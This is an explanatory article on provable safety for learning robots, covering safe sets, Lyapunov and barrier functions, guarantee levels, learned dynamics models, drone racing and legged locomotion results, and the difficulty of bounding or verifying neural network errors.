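# Safety Guarantees for Robots That Learn: Expressive Models and Provable Safety

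## What does it mean to guarantee that a robot is safe?

A safety guarantee for a robot is a mathematical proof that the robot will avoid certain conditions, such as touching an obstacle or overheating a motor, as long as stated assumptions hold. Engineers have written such proofs for decades for machines whose physics they can put into equations. The proofs are harder to write for robots that learn. A drone close to the ground or a legged robot on gravel meets forces that no short equation captures well, so researchers fit neural networks and other flexible functions to recorded data. They must then work out what they can still prove about a robot that relies on these learned models.

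The field that studies this is called safe learning control or learning-based control. It draws on control theory, which starts from a model of the machine and proves properties of its behaviour, and on reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error against a numerical reward, usually without proving anything about that behaviour. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) set out to give the two communities a common vocabulary. They say that guarantees come only from the assumptions and structure that someone has written into the problem.

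### The robot as an equation

The *state* of a robot is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment. For a drone coming straight down, two are enough for a first analysis: its height and its speed. The *command* is what the on-board computer sends to the motors, in this case the total thrust. A *policy*, or controller, is the rule that turns the state into a command, and it may be one line of arithmetic or a neural network with millions of weights. A *dynamics model* predicts the next state from the present state and the command. Both Brunke and colleagues and Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write these relations as

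xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ), with uₖ = π(xₖ),

where k counts time steps, x is the state, u the command, π the policy, and w whatever disturbs the robot from outside, such as a gust.

Nobody knows f exactly for a real machine. Brunke and colleagues therefore split it into two terms:

f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ) = n(xₖ, uₖ) + r(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ).

The *nominal model* n contains what the designer already knows from physics, which for the drone means gravity, mass and thrust. The *residual* r is the unknown remainder, which must be learned from data. If the designer knows nothing in advance, n is zero.

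Ignoring the residual can make a controller unsafe. In one simulation, Brunke and colleagues controlled a quadrotor using a nominal model whose mass and inertia were 150 percent of the true values. A controller that relied on this model alone soon broke its position limit, because the model underestimated how much full thrust would move the vehicle. A second controller estimated the residual from 800 recorded samples, about 80 seconds of data, and stayed inside the limit.

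### Safe sets and the braking drone

The *safe set* contains the states that the designer allows, and its shape is often simple. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) builds it from boxes (a lower and an upper limit on each number in the state), boundaries to stay inside, and obstacles to avoid. Designers also commonly use a margin function, which is negative when the robot has failed. *Safety with Agency* (2025), a study of driver assistance in car racing, counts a car as failed when it is off the track or touching another car. For the descending drone, the margin is its height above the ground.

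A robot can be in the safe set now and still be certain to leave it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so its state is still allowed, but no driver can prevent the crash. A designer therefore needs a set that is *forward invariant* under the robot's policy, meaning that a robot that starts in the set never leaves it. For example, a marble released at rest inside a bowl never climbs higher than the point of release, so the part of the bowl at or below that point is forward invariant for it. A robot will always stay safe if it starts in a forward invariant set that lies wholly within the safe set.

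Hobbs and colleagues call the allowed states the constraint set and reserve "safe set" for the invariant part, while many other authors use "safe set" for the allowed states. Under the second usage, the invariant part needs another name. The largest invariant part that any achievable controller can maintain is called the *viability kernel*.

The drone shows the difference in numbers. Suppose it descends at v = 2 m/s and can brake at a = 4 m/s², counting only the thrust left over once its weight is cancelled. It stops after v/a = 0.5 seconds, and its average speed in that time is 1 m/s, so it covers

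v²/(2a) = 2²/(2 × 4) = 0.5 m.

With no disturbance, it must therefore start braking at a height of 0.5 m or more. At 3 m/s, the minimum height would be a little over 1.1 m. The viability kernel consists of all pairs of height and downward speed for which the height is at least v²/(2a). Hobbs and colleagues use the term inevitable collisions for the states below that height but still above the ground. They derive the same rule for a spacecraft approaching an object.

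The mathematician Mitio Nagumo developed a general test for invariance in the 1940s. He proved that, under mild smoothness conditions, a set of the form h(x) ≥ 0 is invariant exactly when h is not falling at any point of the boundary. In *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) trace control barrier functions back to this theorem. These functions extend Nagumo's condition from the boundary to the whole set.

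### What ignorance costs

Now let the air push the drone downward by an unknown amount, anywhere from nothing to 2 m/s². The push belongs to the residual. In the worst case it cancels half of the braking, which leaves 4 − 2 = 2 m/s², and the stopping distance becomes

2²/(2 × 2) = 1.0 m.

The drone must start to brake at 1.0 m, twice as high as before. It must do so even on calm days, because the push is not known in advance. A better model that lowered the limit on the possible push to 1 m/s² would reduce the distance to 0.67 m, which is the practical reason for learning the residual. If the possible push were as large as the braking, no height would be enough to guarantee a stop.

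The same reasoning can be applied to more complicated machines by using the *reachable set*, which contains every state the robot can get to within a given time under any disturbance the assumptions permit. Half a second after it begins to brake, the drone may be 0.5 to 0.75 m lower and still falling at up to 1 m/s. If no reachable state at any later time touches the ground, the manoeuvre is safe. This is easy to check for two variables, but the standard numerical method works on a grid over the state space, and Schoellig and colleagues note that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At a hundred grid points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points, and the twelve of a full quadrotor model need 10²⁴.

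Someone also has to justify the figure of 2 m/s². No one can measure the push at every height and speed, so the argument needs a way to get from the measured points to the points in between. The usual tool is a *Lipschitz constant*, the greatest rate at which a function's output can change as its input changes. On a road, the Lipschitz constant of the altitude is the steepest gradient. Formally, ρ is a Lipschitz constant of a function h if

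‖h(a) − h(b)‖ ≤ ρ‖a − b‖ for all inputs a and b.

Suppose the drone has measured a push of 0.5 m/s² at a height of 1 m, and the push cannot change by more than ρ = 2 m/s² per metre of height. At 0.75 m, the push is then at most 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.0 m/s². Many error bounds for learned models rely on this step. They therefore depend on ρ, which engineers must still know or assume.

### Reaching the target is a different property

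Since Leslie Lamport's 1977 work on program correctness, computer scientists have distinguished safety, which means that bad things do not happen, from liveness, which means that good things eventually happen. Ames and colleagues apply this distinction to control, where invariance is a safety property and stability, meaning that the system settles at a target, is a liveness property.

*Survey on safe robot control via learning* (El Mabsout, 2022) uses an oven to distinguish safety from stability. Safety might mean that the temperature never exceeds 400°F, and stability that it settles at 200°F. An oven stuck at 350°F would be safe but useless. One that reached 450°F before settling at 200°F would be stable, but might burn out its components. Similarly, a drone controller can have a valid stability proof for a hover 0.3 m above the floor, yet crash because the drone dips 0.4 m below that height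 before settling and the proof doesn't account for the floor.

The standard way to prove stability is a *Lyapunov function*, an energy-like quantity V that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step:

V(xₖ₊₁) − V(xₖ) < 0 whenever xₖ is not the target.

A marble rolling in a bowl with friction loses energy until it rests at the bottom, so we can tell where it will end up without tracing its path. For the oven, El Mabsout defines V as the gap between the present temperature and the desired one. With the heater held at the right constant power, the gap shrinks by the same factor in every interval of equal length, so V falls toward zero and the oven must settle at the desired temperature.

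An unknown residual weakens this result, because a robot under a persistent disturbance generally settles near its target rather than at it. For this case, Schoellig and colleagues use input-to-state stability, which bounds the distance to the target by two terms. The first depends on where the robot started and fades with time, while the second depends on the largest disturbance and does not fade.

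A Lyapunov function can also prove safety. Since V never rises, the states with V below any fixed level form a forward invariant set, and if that set fits inside the safe set, the robot is safe as well as stable. Hobbs and colleagues apply this to a mass on a damped spring whose position x₁ and speed x₂ must both stay between −1 and 1. The function V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂² falls along every motion of the mass, and the ellipse V ≤ 1 fits inside the square of allowed states. The proof covers only the ellipse, though some states outside it are also safe. Ames and colleagues object that the method also makes every smaller ellipse invariant, so the robot is never allowed to drift away from its target, even where drifting would do no harm.

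A machine that must balance has to be stable to be safe. A Segway, for example, throws its rider if it fails to settle upright. Many tasks require both stability and safety, and *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) combines them in a "reach-while-avoid" task, in which every path must eventually reach the goal and no path may pass through an unsafe state.

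### Three levels of guarantee

Proofs also differ in how strong a guarantee they give. Brunke and colleagues represent each safety requirement j with a function cⱼ of state, command and disturbance that is zero or negative when the requirement is met. They distinguish three levels of safety, numbered from weakest to strongest.

| Level | Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| III, hard | Every constraint holds at every step | cⱼ(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ) ≤ 0 for all k and j |
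| II, probabilistic | Constraint j holds with probability at least pⱼ | Pr(cⱼ(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ) ≤ 0) ≥ pⱼ for all k |
| I, encouraged | Violations carry a penalty, or stay within a budget on average | cⱼ ≤ εⱼ, with a penalty that grows with εⱼ; or E[Σₖ cⱼ] ≤ dⱼ |

The level of safety a designer can prove depends largely on what they may assume about the disturbance. A hard guarantee for the drone needs a firm limit on the push, such as the 2 m/s² above. If the push instead follows a bell curve, arbitrarily large pushes are unlikely but possible, so no starting height rules out a crash, and the designer can prove Level II at most.

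In the table, the probability in the Level II formulas applies to each step separately. A drone that receives 50 commands a second goes through 1,000 steps in a 20-second flight. If each step is safe with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the whole flight is safe with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a stricter requirement, that the robot stay in the safe set over the entire horizon with probability at least 1 − δ. To guarantee a 99 percent chance that the whole flight is safe without assuming independence, the drone's designer would have to reduce the risk per step to about one in 100,000.

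The average in Level I can hide many violations in a single run. A robot that completes 99 runs without a violation and commits 100 in the next averages one per run, which meets a budget of one. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that an expected budget does not guarantee safety on individual runs, and that the robot also needs protection at each step.

Encouraging safe behavior can reduce violations. On a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, Brunke and colleagues found that adding a penalty for coming close to the limit substantially reduced violations during learning. Training on safe demonstrations alone does much less. *ActSafeGuard* (2026) reports a test on robot arms in which researchers set position and velocity limits at the extremes of a set of demonstrations, so that every demonstration obeyed them, and then trained two existing policies, π0.5 and Fast-WAM, on that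 data. On average across four manipulation tasks, π0.5 stayed within the position limits in 51 percent of steps and Fast-WAM in 23 percent. These figures don't measure danger, because limits that tight count even a tiny overshoot as a violation, but they do show that training on safe demonstrations fell far short of guaranteeing that the policies would stay within the limits.

Level I is a reasonable choice in some settings. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends soft constraints for exploration in simulation, for constraints that only express preferences, and for violations the robot can recover from, such as going slightly too fast. Hard constraints are appropriate where a single violation would be catastrophic, but they require an accurate model and some tolerance for overcautious behaviour. Real designs mix the levels. A motor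 cannot exceed its maximum thrust whatever the software does, so limits on commands are usually hard even when limits on the state are soft.

### The four parts of a guarantee

Guarantees at every level are conditional, and a complete one includes the assumptions, the property, the probability and the time span. For the drone, the guarantee might be that if the brakes deliver 4 m/s², the air never pushes down by more than 2 m/s², the height and speed readings are exact and braking begins without delay (assumptions), then the drone is certain (probability) not to hit the ground (property) at any later time (time span). A claim that omits any of these parts is hard to judge or to compare with another.

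The property covers only what the designer wrote into the safe set. A proof about the ground is silent about walls.

Research practice and regulation differ greatly in the probability of failure they allow. In the quadrotor simulation described earlier, the successful controller's safety margin came from a 95 percent confidence interval. Hobbs and colleagues recount that commercial aviation requires safety to hold under any failure more likely than "extremely improbable", which means a probability of 10⁻⁹, or about once in a billion flight hours.

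A safety guarantee can cover a fixed number of steps or all future time. A well-known way to extend the first to the second is to check a short plan that ends in a forward invariant set, where the robot can then stay safely. A braking drone needs to look ahead only until it hovers. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its designers use a circular holding pattern instead. Even then, a guarantee for all future time assumes that the drone can hover indefinitely, although its battery will eventually run out.

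Most of the difficulty lies in the assumptions, because the proof is about a model and the robot operates in the real world. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) separates the abstract guarantee, which holds for the model, from the operational guarantee, a claim about the real machine that observation could refute. If the assumptions hold, the abstract guarantee can stand in for the operational one. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) lists ways its own guarantee could fail to carry over to the real machine: a transparent obstacle that the depth sensor misses, a payload that lengthens the stopping distance, and a person who steps into the robot's path after the safety check.

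Small departures from the proof's assumptions can cause a crash. If the drone reacts a tenth of a second late, it loses at least 0.2 m of height before braking begins. If the push turns out to be 3 m/s² rather than 2, only 1 m/s² of braking is left, and a drone that correctly began to brake at 1.0 m hits the ground at 1.4 m/s, even though every step of the proof was correct. The bounds and Lipschitz constants on which the proofs depend are difficult to verify before the robot operates, which Brunke and colleagues count among the field's open problems.

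## What can black-box models represent that hand-written models miss?

A model that predicts the air's force on the drone from the drone's state would let it brake later than a model that assumes the worst case everywhere. How well a model can predict this force depends partly on its *representational power*, the range of functions that models of its kind can approximate.

### Four kinds of model

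The least expressive kind of model is a physics equation with a few unknown numbers. The designer writes the equation and estimates the numbers from recordings of the machine, which is called *system identification*. El Mabsout gives the weight and length of a pendulum as examples of such numbers. For the lift of a propeller, a common equation is f = cΩ², where Ω is the speed of rotation and c is unknown. The designer must know the form of the law in advance, because data can only adjust c. If the lift also depends on how fast the drone moves through the air, no value of c makes the equation right.

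A weighted sum of chosen features is more flexible. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, used one in the simulator for their racing drone, Swift. They modelled the air force along the drone's forward axis as

fₓ = c₁vₓ + c₂vₓ|vₓ| + c₃S + c₄vₓS,

where vₓ is the speed along that axis and S is the average squared motor speed. They chose the four features from their knowledge of the physics and fitted the four weights to flight data. Height is not among the features, so this model cannot express the cushion of air under a drone near the ground, however much data the designer collects. Classical adaptive control, which adjusts a controller during operation, typically relies on a similar form, with unknown weights multiplying known functions. Brunke and colleagues note that it can guarantee stability this way, although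 the weights may never reach their true values.

A neural network learns the residual from data and adds it to the nominal model, so the designer no longer has to choose the features. Neural Lander used this approach to model the air forces on a drone close to the ground, and Neural-Fly used it for wind. The designer must still decide which measurements the network receives, and the network cannot represent the effect of anything else. For example, a network that receives only height and speed predicts the same force in calm air and in a gust if the height and speed are the same.

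An *end-to-end policy* maps sensor readings directly to commands, so the robot needs no separate dynamics model. *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) is one such policy for a racing drone. Its inputs are a black-and-white mask of the racing gates in the camera image, the drone's rotation rates and its motor speeds, and its outputs are four motor commands. The designers had to supply a reward, a map of the track and a simulator for training. An end-to-end policy usually makes no prediction that an engineer could compare with what the robot did next, though SkyDreamer is a partial exception because engineers can read estimates of position and speed from its internal state. *Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) also points out that learned walking policies have no mechanism for obeying constraints that were absent from training.

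Most of these policies learn in simulation, so hand-written physics still plays a part. It has moved from the robot's computer to the simulator.

### The universal approximation theorem

The usual argument for the flexibility of neural networks is the *universal approximation theorem*. George Cybenko proved a version of it in 1989, and other mathematicians later extended it. One common form concerns networks with a single layer of m neurons:

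N(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ).

Here x is the list of inputs, σ is a fixed continuous function that is not a polynomial, and training sets the numbers a, w and b. Take any continuous function g on a closed and bounded set K of inputs, and any tolerance ε > 0. According to the theorem, some network of this form satisfies

|g(x) − N(x)| < ε for every x in K.

Each neuron acts as a feature, so the network is a weighted sum of features. Training chooses these features as well as their weights, whereas in a hand-written model a person chooses the features. If height is among the inputs, the network can represent the effect of a cushion of air even if nobody thought to include it.

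The theorem establishes only that a good network exists. That network may need an impractically large number of neurons, and the theorem applies only if g is continuous. When a walking robot's foot strikes the ground, its speed changes almost instantly. If the designer models this change as a jump, any continuous network must be wrong by at least half the jump somewhere near the strike.

Training may also fail to find good behaviour that the network can represent, as in *Hiking in the Wild* (Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026). They trained a humanoid robot in simulation by sending it towards reachable patches of flat ground, and it climbed onto platforms in 100 percent of trials. Without these targets, the success rate fell to 11.7 percent. Random speed commands, the usual alternative, can teach a robot to spin on the spot instead of crossing an obstacle.

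How much data is needed depends on how quickly g changes. If the push on the drone varies by at most 2 m/s² per metre of height, a reading every 0.1 m, or ten per metre, is enough to know it everywhere to within 0.1 m/s². If the push depends just as strongly on two further variables, the same spacing requires a thousand readings and gives somewhat less accuracy. Kaufmann and colleagues still corrected Swift's simulator with only 800 to 1,000 samples, from about 50 seconds of flight. This was enough because the drone flew the same track repeatedly, and the model had to be accurate only there.

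Outside K, the theorem provides no information. Suppose the drone has recorded a steady push of 0.5 m/s² at every height from 0.75 m upward. Two networks fit these recordings perfectly:

N₁(h) = 0.5 and N₂(h) = 0.5 + 8 × max(0, 0.75 − h).

N₁ and N₂ differ by a single neuron. At a height of 0.25 m, N₁ predicts a push of 0.5 m/s² and N₂ predicts 4.5 m/s², which is more than the drone's 4 m/s² of braking. No recording from above 0.75 m can show which is right.

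### Legged robots on natural terrain

Walking outdoors is difficult to model because so much depends on contact with stones, mud, snow and roots. In *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*, Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026) explain that model predictive control, which plans a short sequence of motions and replans at every step, has to use a simplified model of the robot to run in real time. This makes it less robust on uncertain ground. Policies trained entirely in simulation are now a widely used alternative. They are small by modern AI standards, with fewer than 10 million parameters.

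An early example is *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022), which trained a walking policy for the four-legged robot ANYmal. A teacher policy first learned in simulation with perfect knowledge of the terrain. A student policy then learned to imitate it using noisy, incomplete terrain maps and the robot's sense of its own joints and body. With the student policy, ANYmal completed a 2.2 km mountain hike in Switzerland in 78 minutes, compared with the 76 minutes a hiking planner suggested for people. It never fell, though it stopped for battery changes and a detached shoe. The baseline, an earlier learned policy that could not see the terrain, began to fail at steps 20 cm high. The new policy reliably climbed 30.5 cm steps and walked twice as fast on flat ground. Because both policies were learned, this comparison shows how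 much seeing the terrain helps but doesn't measure the benefit of learning.

Humanoids followed. The robot in *Learning Humanoid Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2024) completed five hikes around Berkeley, about 4.3 miles in total. Zhu and colleagues' policy converts depth images and body sensing directly into joint commands, and it ran over rough ground at up to 2.5 m/s. In simulation it crossed small boxes in 99 percent of trials, while an earlier depth-based method managed 51 percent. Zhu and colleagues also tested a version trained without their penalty for stepping on the edges of terrain:

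| Terrain | Simulation, with penalty | Simulation, without | Real robot, with penalty | Real robot, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs up | 100% | 100% | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Stairs down | 99.95% | 99.82% | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Deep gap | 100% | 99.94% | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The simulator simplified the physics of contact, so balancing on an edge worked in simulation but often ended in a slip on the real robot. As a result, the success rate was 99.94 percent in simulation, but seven of ten real attempts ended in falls. The perfect scores in the table are also weaker evidence than they seem, because ten successes in ten trials are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true failure rate as high as 26 percent.

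Vision adds new ways to fail, such as a blocked lens or glare. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, trained a four-legged robot's teacher policy with its terrain information randomly blanked out, so that it also learned to walk by feel. The student policy estimates how uncertain its view of the terrain is, and a switch cuts off vision when the images look unreliable. The simulated tests used badly corrupted images and five types of terrain, covering stairs, slopes and rough ground. A version without the blanking failed every trial. A version with the blanking but no switch succeeded in 73 to 96 percent of trials, and the full design in 95 to 100 percent. Wang and colleagues left out gaps and high platforms, because a robot that cannot see them cannot prepare for the jump.

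None of these policies came with a formal guarantee. Frey and colleagues call certifying control policies for legged robots an open problem, and describe a substantial gap between what the robots can do and what anyone can prove about them. One difficulty is even defining the safe states when a robot perceives only part of its surroundings.

### Drones against human champions

Drone racing lets robots be compared directly with humans, at speeds where aerodynamic forces are hard to calculate. Swift was the first autonomous drone to race at the level of human champions. Separate software estimated its position from a camera and motion sensors, and a network with two layers of 128 neurons converted the estimate into thrust and rotation commands. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three champions. It lost four races after colliding with the opponent, four after colliding with a gate, and two because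 it was slower.

Kaufmann and colleagues also compared Swift in simulation with a conventional controller that followed a precomputed fastest path. The conventional controller was the quickest under idealised physics and perfect position estimates, but it could not complete a lap once they added realistic air forces or noisy position estimates. Two other learned policies failed in the same way. Unlike these controllers, Swift had been trained with errors measured in real flight. The others improved when they received the same data on position errors, but only Swift reliably finished the track. The result therefore supports learning the residual from real data much more strongly than it supports neural networks as such.

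The drone described in *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) beat three human world champions in an independently organised knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. It locates the gates with one camera, and a network with three layers of 64 neurons sends commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. The drone reached about 100 km/h. A rival with separate modules for estimation, planning and control reached 43.2 km/h in the time trial, according to *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025). The teams differed in more than their controllers, so the gap can't be attributed to the network alone.

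MonoRace failed fairly often. Its most reliable network completed 38 of 43 flights, and the faster one that won the time trial completed five of seven. Both of the faster network's crashes occurred because the accelerometer hit its 16 g limit, which made the position estimate inaccurate. The team added a hand-written correction that replaces the accelerometer reading with the acceleration predicted by a physics model of the drone when the sensor saturates. All three flights with this correction succeeded. MonoRace also could not detect other drones, and it flew into a competitor in a four-drone race.

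SkyDreamer moved more of the task into a single network and reached 21 m/s. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) addressed collisions by training drones against a varied population of simulated opponents. Three of these drones at a time then raced against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion who had earlier won three of nine races against Swift. The drones covered 92 percent of the race distance on average before finishing or crashing, and Schaepper covered 58 percent. A motion-capture system supplied every drone's position, so they did not face the perception problem that MonoRace had to solve. Training involved at most four drones, and average completion fell to 56 percent in simulated races with eight.

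*High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar decline for a drone trained only among stationary obstacles. The drone succeeded in every real flight through the two easier indoor courses, but in only 64 of 100 simulated flights among dense moving obstacles.

The evidence for Swift, MonoRace, SkyDreamer and the drones from Geles and colleagues comes from flights and races, and none of it proves that any of these systems will avoid a crash under stated conditions.

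### Domain randomisation

A policy that learns in simulation has to cope with the differences between the simulator and the real robot. A common method is *domain randomisation*. For each practice run, the simulator draws a new set of physical conditions ξ, such as mass, drag and motor strength, from ranges that the designer has chosen. Training then looks for the policy π with the highest average reward:

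maximise E[J(π, ξ)] over all policies π,

where J(π, ξ) is the reward that π collects under conditions ξ, and E is the average over the simulator's draws. A hard guarantee would instead require that π never fail under any permitted ξ.

The braking drone shows that training to minimize the average penalty can select a policy that sometimes crashes. Suppose the simulator applies no push in 99 percent of runs and a push of 2 m/s² in the remaining 1 percent, and the drone cannot sense whether it is being pushed. A policy that brakes at 0.5 m crashes only when there is a push, while one that brakes at 1.0 m never crashes. If the penalty is 5 points for a crash and 0.1 point per run for the slower descent, the average penalties are 0.05 for the first policy and 0.1 for the second, so training selects the first. Raising the crash penalty to 20 points reverses the choice, but the cautious drone still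 has no protection against a push stronger than any in the simulator.

Averaging also reduces performance. Frey and colleagues describe the result as an average solution that fits no particular robot or environment exactly. Some newer policies recover part of the lost performance by estimating the actual conditions while the robot operates.

The robustness that domain randomisation provides varies widely. One of the learned policies that collapsed in Kaufmann and colleagues' comparison had trained with it, but MonoRace relied on it successfully. For most of MonoRace's networks, Bahnam and colleagues varied nearly all of about 30 physical parameters by 40 to 50 percent. The drone finished its fastest lap even though the measured forces and motor speeds at times differed from the nominal model by more than 30 percent.

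Bahnam and colleagues also ran each network 100 times in simulation, varying every parameter by up to 30 percent, and about 90 percent of the runs succeeded. The simulated lap times closely matched the real ones. The crash rates matched less closely, because some real crashes came from errors in the vision system that the simulator did not accurately reproduce.

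## Why is it harder to guarantee anything about a more expressive model?

Suppose an engineer replaces the braking drone's fixed limit of 2 m/s² on the downward push with a learned model of the air. The model predicts a push of 0.5 m/s², and the engineer believes its error is at most 0.5 m/s². If so, the push is at most 1 m/s², and by the earlier calculation the drone can wait until its height is 0.67 m to brake, instead of 1.0 m. But if the drone waits and the true push is 2 m/s², only 2 m/s² of braking is left, and the drone hits the ground at about 1.15 m/s.

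The arithmetic was right, but the error bound was wrong. An engineer can often justify an error bound for a formula with one unknown constant. This is much harder for a neural network, partly because there is too little data and partly because the calculations are too long.

### No first move is safe without prior knowledge

A robot that must stay safe while it learns needs some knowledge of its dynamics before its first experiment. *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2023) considers a robot that must never leave a region S and whose next state is f(x), where x is its current state and f is unknown. If f could be any function, then for every starting state, some candidate f sends the robot out of S at the next step. No data exist yet to rule that candidate out, so no starting state is provably safe.

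Ahmadi and colleagues therefore assume that f belongs to a known set U₀ of possible dynamics. A starting state counts as safe only if every member of U₀ would keep the robot in S for the required number of steps. Each trajectory the robot completes rules out the members that are inconsistent with it, so more starting states can be proved safe.

For example, let a robot's state be a single number x and its next state be ax, where a is unknown, and let S contain the states from −1 to 1. If a is known to lie between 0 and 4, any start within 0.25 of zero is safe for one step. If the robot then starts at 0.2 and moves to 0.25, a must be 1.25, so any start within 0.8 of zero is safe for one step. With no limit on a, the only start known to be safe is zero, but a robot that starts there stays there whatever a is, so the experiment reveals nothing about a.

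A more expressive model has a larger U₀, and a starting state is provably safe only if it is safe under every candidate in U₀. Enlarging U₀ can therefore shrink the provably safe set but never grow it. Each observation may also reveal less about f. For a linear system with n state variables, the algorithm of Ahmadi and colleagues either recovers the dynamics exactly from at most n safe one-step experiments or proves that safe learning is impossible. If f could instead be any function with a given Lipschitz constant, an experiment would narrow down f only near the states it visited. For nonlinear systems, Ahmadi and colleagues keep most of the linear structure and add a remainder with bounded growth.

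Rough knowledge of what the commands do can also be enough to guarantee safety. Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, split a robot's motion into an unknown drift and the effect of the command. They prove that a controller that measures only the present state can't guarantee safety, even with an exact model of the command's effect, but that it can if it also has a record of the last moment, however short. The controller infers the current drift from the robot's latest velocity and command, then adjusts the command to turn the robot back from the boundary. This requires knowing little more about the command's effect than its direction, for example that steering a bicycle left turns it left.

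However, this proof holds only if commands act directly on every state variable and corrections can be of any size. The braking drone meets neither condition, because thrust changes its speed at once but its height only later, and it can brake at no more than 4 m/s².

Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, also need initial information, although their system is linear with one state variable and two unknown constants. Given that information, they find that safety need not slow learning when random disturbances are large enough, because the corrections that keep the system within its limits also produce informative data. The performance lost by not knowing the dynamics then grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, which is the best achievable rate even without a safety constraint.

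### Average error and worst error

Prior knowledge makes learning possible, but the learned model still needs an error bound, and training doesn't supply one. Schoellig and colleagues note that training commonly minimises the mean squared error,

(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ĝ(xᵢ))²,

where yᵢ is the push measured in state xᵢ and ĝ(xᵢ) is the push that the model predicts. A safety proof needs the largest error in any state the robot may reach. Suppose the model is wrong by 0.05 m/s² on 999 recordings and by 3 m/s² on one. The square root of its mean squared error is about 0.11 m/s², and an engineer who used that figure as a bound would be wrong by a factor of more than 25.

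The robot also passes through states that lie between the recordings. Let g be the true push, and let s be the recorded state nearest to x. Then

|g(x) − ĝ(x)| ≤ |g(s) − ĝ(s)| + (L + L̂)‖x − s‖,

where L and L̂ are Lipschitz constants of the truth and of the model. The constants add because the truth may rise between s and x while the model falls. Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025), in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, use a version in which the two constants are equal and a further term allows for measurement noise. For the drone, let both constants be 2 m/s² per metre and the error at the nearest recording be 0.1 m/s². At a distance of 0.1 m, the bound is 0.1 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.5 m/s², the figure the engineer relied on. At 0.5 m, it is 2.1 m/s², and the learned model is no better than the original worst case.

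A flexible model can have a large L̂. The network N₂ in the previous section changes by up to 8 m/s² per metre, and a model that steep would raise the bound at 0.1 m from 0.5 to 1.1 m/s². An engineer can try to work out L̂ from the network's weights, but L is a property of the air. Recordings can only show that L is at least some value, since the push may have changed faster between them. Ataei and colleagues therefore take L as given, and they point out that most modern network designs have no worst-case error bound that is practical to compute.

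The bound is small everywhere only if every possible state is close to a recording. If each state variable is scaled to run from 0 to 1 and the resulting cube is divided into cells with sides of 0.1, two variables give 100 cells, and the twelve variables of a full quadrotor model give 10¹². At 50 recordings a second, it would take more than 600 years to record one state in each of those 10¹² cells. The bound would also be weaker than with two variables, because the corners of a cell are 0.17 from its centre in twelve dimensions and 0.07 in two.

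Stronger assumptions about the truth reduce the amount of data needed. Suppose the engineer also knows that the *slope* of the push changes by at most 8 m/s² per metre for each metre of height. With exact recordings every 0.1 m and straight lines drawn between them, the error is then at most 8 × 0.1²/8 = 0.01 m/s². With only the limit of 2 m/s² per metre on the slope itself, the error could be as large as 0.1 m/s².

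Ataei and colleagues use bounds of this kind in a network whose last stage is made of splines, smooth curves pieced together from polynomials. In a navigation task among other moving agents, the method reduced the average collision rate from 1.8 to 1.1 percent. Some collisions remained even though the method's error bound is a worst-case bound, which holds only if the assumed Lipschitz constants are right.

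### Checking a network exactly

Some questions about a network can be answered without data. An engineer might ask whether a braking policy could ever command less than full thrust when the drone is below 0.5 m and still falling. The answer depends only on the network's weights, which the engineer has.

Many networks are built from *ReLU* neurons, which output max(0, z) for an input z. Each neuron is either active and passes on its input unchanged, or inactive and outputs zero. Once the status of every neuron is fixed, the network is a linear function, and standard methods can quickly check whether a guarantee holds. But n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of statuses, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

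*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that deciding whether some permitted input leads to a given kind of output is *NP-complete*. Checking that a given input does so is quick. Finding one may take far longer, because no known method is always fast for any NP-complete problem, and such a method for one would give a fast method for all of them.

The proof turns a logical puzzle into a network, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y or z" becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y − z), which is 0 only when all three are 0. The puzzle consists of many such "or" conditions, and the network counts how many hold. Its output can equal the total number of conditions exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast way to check every ReLU network would therefore also solve every puzzle of this type quickly.

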